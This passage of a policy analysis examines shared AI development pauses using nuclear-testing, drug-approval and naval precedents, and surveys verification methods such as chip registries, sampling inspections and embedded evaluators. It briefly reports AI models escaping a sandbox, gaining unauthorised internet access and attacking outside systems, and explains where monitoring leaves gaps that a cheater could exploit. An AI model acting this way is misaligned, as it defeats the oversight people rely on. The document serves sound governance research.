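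### What each side prepared

The United States kept contractors and specialists employed in Nevada through seismic research, work on nuclear rockets and a programme for peaceful nuclear explosions. By 1961 the Nevada site had eight or ten places where the laboratories could set off a full-scale underground explosion. In the Pacific, where the largest atmospheric tests had taken place, the United States dismantled its facilities and disbanded the military task force that ran those tests. The task force was disbanded on 30 June 1961, two months before the Soviet Union resumed testing.

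American officials limited their test preparations partly because they feared publicity. In May 1961 the official in charge of weapons work at the Atomic Energy Commission warned that disclosure might make the United States appear to be negotiating in bad faith. Reporters toured the Nevada site in July and wrote about the new tunnels. At the end of August the commission had not yet authorised any drilling of vertical test holes and was still planning its purchase of essential cable.

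The Soviet Union prepared more thoroughly and in greater secrecy. Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues (2005), drawing on Russian publications, report in *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* that during the moratorium the country built a large test area on that Arctic archipelago for bombs of around 100 megatons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says that workers began digging tunnels there for underground tests in 1960.

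The Soviet leaders may have made these preparations before deciding to break the moratorium. *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), an American intelligence estimate that the State Department later published, dates the decision to about late July 1961, after many months of contingency work at the sites. It attributes the decision to military pressure for new tests and to the Berlin crisis. It also suggests that in the spring the Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume testing first and take the blame.

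| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to resume | probably late July 1961 | 5 September 1961 (underground only) |
| First underground or atmospheric test | 1 September 1961 | 15 September 1961 |
| First atmospheric test | 1 September 1961 | 25 April 1962 |

The United States resumed testing in two weeks, but returning to full testing took longer. Officials told the laboratories that meeting the date mattered more than collecting data from the first explosion. The Pacific tests did not begin for nearly eight months, partly because Kennedy was reluctant to test in the atmosphere. The Atomic Energy Commission had estimated that it would need at least three months to prepare larger tests outside the country. Some equipment problems lasted much longer, and one high-altitude test succeeded only on the fourth attempt, in October 1962.

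The Soviet Union tested heavily once the moratorium ended. Khalturin and colleagues count 24 atmospheric tests at Novaya Zemlya in 1958, with a total yield of 16 megatons, and 24 in the last months of 1961, with a total yield of 86 megatons. The largest test released about 58 megatons, according to the estimate they consider most reliable. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had advanced through testing during the moratorium, but the Soviet Union was better prepared to resume and so gained a head start.

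In Gan's example of a monitored pause, cooperation could last only until about month seven if restarting took three months. If restarting took eight months, the agreement could not begin at the original cost of monitoring.

### The fear of secret tests

The United States was also close to ending the moratorium. In mid-1961 Defence Secretary McNamara recommended, in *Letter From Secretary of Defense McNamara to the President’s Adviser on Disarmament*, preparing to test and resuming if negotiations failed. He compared a future in which both countries tested with two views of the present, one in which neither was testing and one in which only the Soviet Union was. His main difficulty was that he could not tell which view was true. The Soviet Union could have tested underground "with next to no risk of detection", and in three years such tests might have produced one or even two new generations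 of weapons.

McNamara wrote that if the United States could be sure its rival was not testing, the case for resuming tests would be weaker. Ogle's history reports that neither country tested during the moratorium. Poor monitoring therefore pushed the United States towards ending a delay that its rival was still observing. A similar problem arises in the models of late detection, where a party that complies cannot prove it.

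But detecting explosions would not have been enough, because the Soviet advantage came from preparing to test, which the moratorium allowed. Kennedy drew this conclusion in early 1962, when he said that the United States would demand inspections for test preparations as well as monitors to detect tests, as Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported.

A rule against preparation has a drawback, because a country that cannot restart testing quickly gives its rival less reason to comply. But a country that visibly prepares to restart may look as if it is about to cheat. Inspectors could report what each side had built but could not establish its purpose, since the tunnels in Nevada would have helped the United States whether it planned to break the moratorium or only to respond if its rival did.

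Readiness to resume testing also fades. When the two countries banned atmospheric tests in 1963, the American military insisted on remaining able to resume them promptly. The Air Force supplied special aircraft, and laboratory staff took part in exercises. But as a return to atmospheric testing came to seem less likely, the money went to other programmes, and the effort had effectively ended by 1975. Ogle's editors conclude that people and equipment stay available only if they have closely related work to do, and the contrast between Nevada and the Pacific supports this conclusion.

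During the moratorium, the laboratories stopped test explosions but continued to design weapons. Robert Thorn, a Los Alamos deputy director quoted by the editors, said in 1985 that the laboratories had approved some weapons without testing them because they trusted their calculations too much. Later tests confirmed some of the designs and exposed faults in others. An AI pause that stopped evaluations while development continued could similarly leave faults undetected, so a pause meant to improve safety would need to stop development while evaluations continued.

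France was outside the moratorium and tested its first bomb in February 1960. McNamara expected neither France nor China to join a test ban until it had the weapons it wanted, and both went on testing in the atmosphere after the 1963 treaty, as the National Security Archive notes. The leading powers could tolerate this because the newcomers were years behind. AI companies in a shared delay would be much less able to tolerate outsiders if the closest were only months behind.

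### Whether drug review delays everyone equally

Drug approval differs from both moratoria because companies do not have to trust that their rivals will comply. A company that sells an unapproved drug in the United States breaks the law, whatever its rivals do. The main question is whether rivals need the same amount of time to complete the same test.

*Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues, 2010) studied 1,080 new drugs submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1950 and 2006 and later approved. It ranked the drugs by order of entry into a market and found that later entrants waited longer for approval, by about 3.6 months for each standard deviation in the logarithm of entry order. On this logarithmic scale, moving from first to second place adds roughly as much delay as moving from second to fourth.

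Characteristics of the disease accounted for much more of the pattern than characteristics of the company, so pressure from patients is a likelier explanation than established companies' influence over the regulator. Patients who have no treatment press for a first drug, and this pressure weakens once one is available. Carpenter and colleagues' model predicts that a later drug can wait longer even if it is better. Their sample includes only drugs that were eventually approved, so it does not show whether later entrants also failed more often.

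Medical devices show the opposite pattern. Stern (2017) found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* that the first device of its kind spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in review than those that followed. That implies average review times of about 28 months for pioneers and 21 for followers. The extra delay cost a pioneer at least 7 percent of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market, and small firms were less likely to go first.

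Clear guidance on what the FDA wanted to see shortened medical device reviews, while technical novelty explained little of the difference in review times. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that approval times for later devices fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months, after the FDA published such guidance.

A common test can therefore increase or reduce a leader's advantage. In the two-lab example, laboratory A starts six months ahead. If its review took 7.2 months longer than B's, as in the device study, A would finish about a month after B. If B's review took 3.6 months longer, A's lead would grow to 9.6 months. These are only illustrations, and a follower six months behind might apply too early to benefit from what the regulator learned from the pioneer's review. AI reviews could follow the device pattern because AI tests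 are still new. A regulator could reduce the leader's disadvantage by publishing its criteria before it receives the first system.

In a dissertation at Emory University, Yan found that the first drug to arrive had a market share about 23 percentage points higher than its followers over its first five years. Followers that arrived within two years reduced this advantage, and later ones did worse the longer they took. These findings fit Gan's assumption that the prize depends on the time between arrivals, but they do not show whether the advantage would stay the same if every drug arrived a few years later.

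### Paying for time that everyone loses

Even when testing delays all rivals equally, it can reduce what each of them gains. A patent normally lasts 20 years from the date of application, and it keeps running while a company tests a drug that it cannot yet sell. In 1984 Congress introduced patent-term restoration to give back part of the lost time.

The FDA's *Small Business Assistance Frequently Asked Questions Patent Term Restoration Program* divides the regulatory period into a testing phase, from the start of permitted human trials to the application for approval, and an approval phase, from the application to the decision. The statute, published on GovInfo, lets a company recover patent time equal to half of the testing phase and all of the approval phase, less any time in which it did not act with due diligence. The extension can't exceed five years or leave more than 14 years of protection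 after approval.

Suppose trials begin in year 4 of a patent that has already been granted. The trials take six years and the FDA's review takes one, so sales begin in year 11 with nine years of protection left. The law restores four of the seven years lost, three for the trials and one for the review, which raises the protected sales period to 13 years.

Rivals with the same timetable lose and recover the same amount of patent time, so the delay does not change their relative positions. The lost time benefits generic manufacturers, who can enter when the patent expires. The 1984 law also helped them by letting them prepare their applications before that date. Otherwise, the original company would have kept its monopoly while they waited for approval.

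Data exclusivity, another form of protection, avoids the problem because it begins only at approval. The US patent office (USPTO) manual describes a five-year period for drugs with a new active ingredient, during which the original company's test data has special protection. A longer review postpones this period but does not shorten it.

The European Union offers medical devices no such compensation, although a longer assessment uses up more of the patent, as it does with drugs. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, discusses a model in which three additional years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13 percent. That figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

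AI companies may depend less on patents, but waiting also costs them money because their chips age and their loan payments continue. A government could compensate them for a required delay, but it would have to avoid rewarding companies that were slow for their own reasons. The due-diligence rule in patent restoration addresses that problem.

### How the cases compare with AI

| | Visibility | Time to restart | What can grow during the wait |
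|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | High, because construction takes years | Years | Ships and bases outside the limits |
| Nuclear tests | High for large atmospheric tests, low for small underground ones | Two weeks to eight months for the United States | Weapon designs and test sites |
| Drugs | High, because companies sell openly | None, because each product waits separately | Research on other drugs |
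| AI development | Low without access to data centres | Probably short if staff and chips stay in use | Chips, software and unreleased models |

Like underground nuclear testing, AI training is harder to detect from outside than battleship building. It takes place in data centres that also serve customers, so an outsider may see little difference when a company resumes development. Inspectors with access to the chips or the buildings might learn more, but how much is a technical question.

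Restarting after an AI pause would probably be faster than restarting American nuclear tests in the Pacific was. AI companies could keep their engineers on safety research and their data centres on existing services, much as other programmes kept the Nevada site active. This would let a company respond quickly to a rival that cheated, but it would also help the cheater. The naval powers had two years' notice and then several more years before new battleships were ready, whereas a rival in an AI pause might have only weeks.

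A more serious difference is that the inputs to AI training can keep growing during a pause. The naval treaty fixed the total tonnage of the ships it covered, but a pause in AI training would not by itself stop companies from buying chips, which is why the response window shrinks in Gan's simulation. The closest historical parallel is Novaya Zemlya, where the moratorium gave the Soviet Union time to build a test area that let it resume testing on a much larger scale.

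A drug company earns nothing from a drug while it waits for approval, but an AI company can use an unreleased model for its own research. A drug-style testing rule for AI would therefore have to cover internal use to delay capability as well as sales.

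## Technical studies of what monitors can check

To confirm that every party to an AI pause has paused, monitors would need to know where nearly all the AI chips are, what those chips are doing, and whether researchers are still improving the methods that will later run on them. With existing tools, monitors can locate chips fairly well, but they can learn much less about how the chips are used and very little about research progress.

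Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed methods that two distrustful governments could use to check each other's compliance. They assumed that a government might spend billions of dollars secretly breaking an agreement, so they wanted checks that would make a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. They concluded that countries could probably verify many agreements, even at short notice, if political will was strong and each side let the other's inspectors in. But most of the methods would need years of development first.

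The readiness estimates in the table are theirs and date from November 2024. The lags are rough inferences from how each method works once it is in place.

| Method | What it reveals | Likely detection lag | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared sites and a chip registry | Who owns the declared chips and where they are | Until someone checks the declaration | Low | Under a year |
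| Inspections and chip counts | Whether the declared chips are there | Up to the time between visits | Medium | Under a year |
| Cameras and monitored exits | Whether chips leave or someone alters them | Hours or days | High | Under two years for exits |
| Satellite images | New data centres, chip factories and power supplies | Months, perhaps before a site opens | Low | Under a year |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Hours or days | Low | Two to four years |
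| Training records, partly re-run | What the chips computed | Weeks or months | Very high | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Limits on data links | Whether groups of chips could train together | Days, with cameras | Medium | Small changes to existing equipment |
| Secure processors beside the chips | Where chips are and what they compute | Minutes or days | Medium | Two to three years |
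| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything that staff know | Days to years | High for staff | No new technology |

### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart propose that monitors track chips instead of searching for secret buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and only a small fraction are likely to contain AI chips. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, so monitors could follow new chips from those plants to the data centres. Existing chips are harder to trace. Millions were already in use in 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them.

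Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of counting every one. If 1 percent of the declared chips were missing, checking 300 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap. If 0.1 percent were missing, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance. The time between visits matters more for a shared delay. With a visit every six months, inspectors would discover a removal three months late on average and six months late at worst. In Gan's simulation, the follower's catch-up time falls to 5.7 months after two years of pausing, so inspectors could then discover a removal too late.

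Cameras and jointly monitored exits, which have a precedent in nuclear treaties, would reduce this lag to days, but they would require a permanent foreign presence at some of a country's most valuable sites. Moving chips into a few large facilities would make monitoring easier, and the chips could still belong to many owners.

A less intrusive method would let chips prove their location. Servers in known places would send a chip timed messages, and a quick reply would show that the chip was nearby. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could protect their keys from a capable state and expected better chips to take at least two years.

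### Finding out what the chips do

Monitors have to tell permitted uses of chips from forbidden ones, because companies use the same chips to train models and to serve customers. Even a complete count of chips would not show whether companies were keeping to a delay. Switching all the chips off would be easy to verify but would stop services that people depend on.

In one approach, the operator of a data centre keeps a record of every job its chips run. Monitors then repeat a sample of these jobs in a data centre that both sides trust and check that the results match. This would reveal more than any other physical check, but it requires access to code and models. Scher and Thiergart suggest that, in a tense enough world, a government might guard these as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

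The records have to cover nearly all chip time. Suppose a country has a million chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours, or less than three days on all the chips together. If monitors could account for 98 percent of the chips' time, the other 2 percent would be enough to complete such a run in just under five months. At 99.8 percent, the run would take about four years.

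Even 10²⁶ operations may be too high a threshold. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than that, and many of them far fewer. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A run of 10²⁵ operations would take about two weeks using the unexplained 2 percent.

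Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting the links between chips. Chips usually have to exchange a great deal of data during a large training run, but very little when answering questions in text. Monitors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links within each group and slow links to anything outside it. They could check the equipment with cameras and inspections, without seeing any code. The limits would also hamper some permitted uses, such as work with images and video, and might become less effective with new training methods.

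In another method, an inspector would briefly examine the code running on some chips to confirm that they were only answering customers' requests, record how much power they drew, and later watch for changes in that pattern. Scher and Thiergart consider the power measurements alone too unreliable against a determined government.

Secure processors could eventually do much of this work automatically. Each would sit beside an AI chip and report or restrict what the chip does. A case around both would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. Development might take one or two years, and production and installation another. Both sides would also have to be sure that nobody had built a hidden weakness into the device.

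Two trends make all of these checks harder. Better distributed training lets separate data centres work as one, so monitors may have to cover sites with only about 5,000 chips. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model, and the research behind them leaves little physical trace.

People are monitors' best source of information about research. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of specialists could contribute to frontier AI or to the design and manufacture of chips, few enough for monitors to keep track of where they work. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for verifying many kinds of claim. But the timing of reports is unpredictable, since an employee might report a secret project within a day, after a year or never.

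With full access, inspectors could probably detect chip removal within days and misuse of declared chips within weeks or months.

### What a limit should measure

A complete pause is simpler to check because any forbidden work is a violation. An agreement to slow down also needs a quantity that monitors can measure and that closely tracks capability.

Compute is the easiest quantity to tie to physical evidence. But Epoch AI notes that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed cap on it becomes less restrictive each year.

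Gan's common rule limits a company's *research share*, the part of its compute that goes to capability research. Outsiders could hardly measure this share, because research, safety work and customer service run on the same machines, though someone inside the company might be able to. A company that stayed under the limit could still move its compute back into research as soon as the limit ended.

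*Benchmark scores* measure what models can do, but individual tests become less useful as scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, scores rose from 43.9 percent in 2020 to 90.2 percent in 2025. Understanding AI, a newsletter, notes that about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model could hardly score much above 93 percent without cheating. Indexes that combine several tests stay useful for longer because their makers can add harder ones, but a model's score still depends on which tests the index includes.

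*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each piece of text that actually comes next, its average loss over N pieces is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and its perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of eight means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely pieces. A better model has a lower perplexity.

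On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published OpenAI's own figures. He suggested that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

The measure covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, that difference equals about 19 months of progress.

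OpenAI's figures show the same problem over a longer period. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A ceiling at about GPT-4's level would have done little to prevent the large capability gains during that time. The figures are somewhat uncertain because OpenAI tested its models on little text and changed how it divides text into pieces.

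Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the size of this gap for models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behave similarly, a ceiling on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies under a ceiling would put more effort into improvements it didn't limit.

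Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar objection on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in return, offered to work on shared measures, and called loss an excellent research tool. But he noted that loss does not account for reinforcement learning and has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. In Lorica's summary of the reply, a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

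The AI Futures Project still thinks limiting pre-training perplexity would help. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list four difficulties that Pachocki had acknowledged: laboratories' figures are hard to compare, a figure does not show what a model can do, progress outside pre-training goes unmeasured, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. They think an independent body could solve the first problem by testing every company's models on the same text. They also warn that companies could game the measure, and auditors would still need access to the training code and data to prevent this.

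Larsen and colleagues worry more about discoveries that companies have made but not yet used. These could leak, or a company could apply them all at once if it broke the agreement. Unused algorithms would therefore shorten the response window during a delay, just as additional chips do in Gan's simulation. For this reason, they would also limit research on pretraining algorithms, although monitors would find such research much harder to check than a finished model.

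### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have usually seen a model only shortly before its release. That is too late to detect a secret advance, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that it is also too late to catch some safety risks, which arise while a company uses a model internally. Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every frontier company give a permanent outside team the kind of access its own employees have, and called this the key step for verifying promises to slow down.

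Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for a team from METR on 15 October. The company said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

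According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's first large assessment using this access took eleven weeks and the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time evaluators. METR held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

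People outside the company could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would support the view that progress had continued at its old pace apart from one jump. The acceleration was clear only from the unreleased models. An evaluator who could detect it during normal competition could probably also tell whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace.

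In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned this only when METR published the review on 5 November. That lag of nearly four months is close to the longest that some versions of the pacing game can tolerate. A monitor who only had to report whether a training run had begun could report much faster.

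The public also saw little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on missing evidence. That might be enough for a shared delay, because rivals mainly need the conclusions.

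Rivals would have to trust the evaluator. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. A rival deciding whether to stop its own work might well want an evaluator that the other company could not dismiss.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models. METR will begin by examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

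In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised assessors employee-like access. Critics interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme falls far short of this. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation with any employee the company has not approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

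*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

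These assignments concern the behaviour of models and the quality of safeguards, so they would not verify a delay. To verify one, a team would need to see how the company used all its computing power, speak freely to its researchers, and quickly alert the company's rivals.

### When openness threatens security

According to Gan's summary of their work, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure compliance can itself threaten security. Each side has to reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but not so much that its rival can exploit what it learns. If a country cannot safely reveal enough to convince its rival, the two cannot agree, even if monitoring is cheap. Gan's simulation leaves out this security risk, so it probably overstates how long a pause could last between countries with much to hide.

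A rival could use a full list of data centres to choose targets in a war, and repeating a training job could expose the model. Companies face a milder form of this problem. Anthropic redacted material to avoid helping its competitors, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing perplexity figures gave OpenAI's rivals a clearer picture of its position.

Some methods would reduce this danger by revealing only a short answer. A trusted data centre could repeat a job and report only whether it matched the declaration, and a chip could confirm which region it was in without revealing its address. But these methods depend on hardware that both sides trust, and most of it was still years away when Scher and Thiergart wrote. Countries that wanted to pause soon would have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras and interviews, which reveal much more.

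## What AI companies and governments have said and done about delaying together

Inspectors and evaluators are useful only if rivals want a shared delay. Several AI leaders have said they would slow down if everyone else did. If they mean it, they are not in a deadlock, in which a party prefers racing to waiting together. But they could sincerely say this in either a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would cheat once sure that the others had stopped, or a stag hunt, in which each would keep waiting as long as the others did.

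### Conditional support for slowing down

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. Hassabis said he thought so. In a joint session with Hassabis, Amodei said that American companies could not slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and an agreement with them would be hard to enforce. He argued that if the United States stopped selling chips to those adversaries, the race would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was confident that the two of them could work something out.

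In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to set a common pace. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a pause. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed; such knowledge would matter in a stag hunt.

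On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, since the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

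The essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei promised the parties that are ahead that an equal delay would preserve their position, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

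Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also said that development needed to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Neither statement committed OpenAI to a slower pace. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

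The companies' safety policies have also made restraint depend on competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework warned that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, provides for a delay if the company's leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

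These clauses mostly concern safeguards, but they would complicate a shared delay. Under OpenAI's clause, one careless company could loosen the requirements on a careful one. Under Anthropic's, there might be no delay in a close race, because no company would be confident that it was ahead. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules.

### Pauses that companies took alone

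OpenAI paused training twice in two months. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. Axios described this as a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

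OpenAI still presented a new personal assistant and other products at its developer conference on 29 September, in the middle of the second pause (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It began both pauses in response to its own failures and ended them without any condition on what rivals did. The pauses show that a leading company will stop training for a week or two when it has lost control of a model, but they are weaker evidence about whether it would accept a long delay as a precaution.

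Anthropic's delay is closer to that case. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

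The AI Futures Project modelled a six-week halt in pretraining during which other research and development continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the halt postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in the group's takeoff model. Researchers could still look for better algorithms and improve existing models, so they would recover most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement.

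Amodei's six weeks refers to the delay in releasing a model, while Lifland's few days refers to the resulting delay in research. Anthropic may have to sell an older model for six weeks longer than planned, and could lose customers as a result. But if its research barely slows, its long-run position barely suffers and the world gains little time. Lifland's estimate also leaves out the value of better security, which is the purpose of the delay and could be worth more than the few days gained.

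In the same essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research, and he proposed a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) separately used the AI Futures Project's model to simulate such waits in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

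| Delay | AI Futures Project's estimate of the postponement | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week halt in pretraining, once | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | – |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 2 months and 3.5–5 months (for a wait of 60–90 days) | 126 days |

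A repeated wait delays progress more than a single one because it slows every round in which AI helps to build better AI. The total delay is still much shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped for because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The estimates for repeated waits also assume that developers keep to them throughout the takeoff.

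Rivals kept releasing models during these months. Google DeepMind gave selected users Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks by the count of the testing company Artificial Analysis. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Anthropic's best public model on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The rivals' releases don't show that they took advantage of Anthropic's restraint, because Anthropic announced its delay only afterward, on 30 November, and developers train and test a model well before they release it. Finding out how rivals respond to a pause would require comparing their training plans before and after they heard of it.

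### The White House Accord

The companies' most prominent joint commitment does not mention speed. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

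1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The voluntary accord creates no regulatory requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu). The six companies had already adopted several of the practices, according to Deutscher's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026).

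Gan applies the model of racing labs to the accord and predicts that the accord will not slow them. Each lab can still choose how much computing power to use for capability research, so the racing hurdle stays at 8.3 percent a month.

The audits could make development safer without slowing it, but racing would cancel part of the gain. If the audits made safety research 25 percent more productive and the labs kept the same speed, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But speed would now be less dangerous, so the labs would raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk would fall only to 66 percent. Turning the four layers into law would not change this, because each company would still choose its own speed.

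Gan's model doesn't account for how well the audits would work, and assumes each lab chooses its speed only once. The signers' regular meetings might build enough trust for a later agreement on speed, but they could also create legal trouble. Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring on this concern.

### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition. Courts condemn some, such as price-fixing, almost automatically, and judge others under the *rule of reason*, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. A joint slowdown is a difficult case because it would limit competition in innovation, while its main benefit would be safety.

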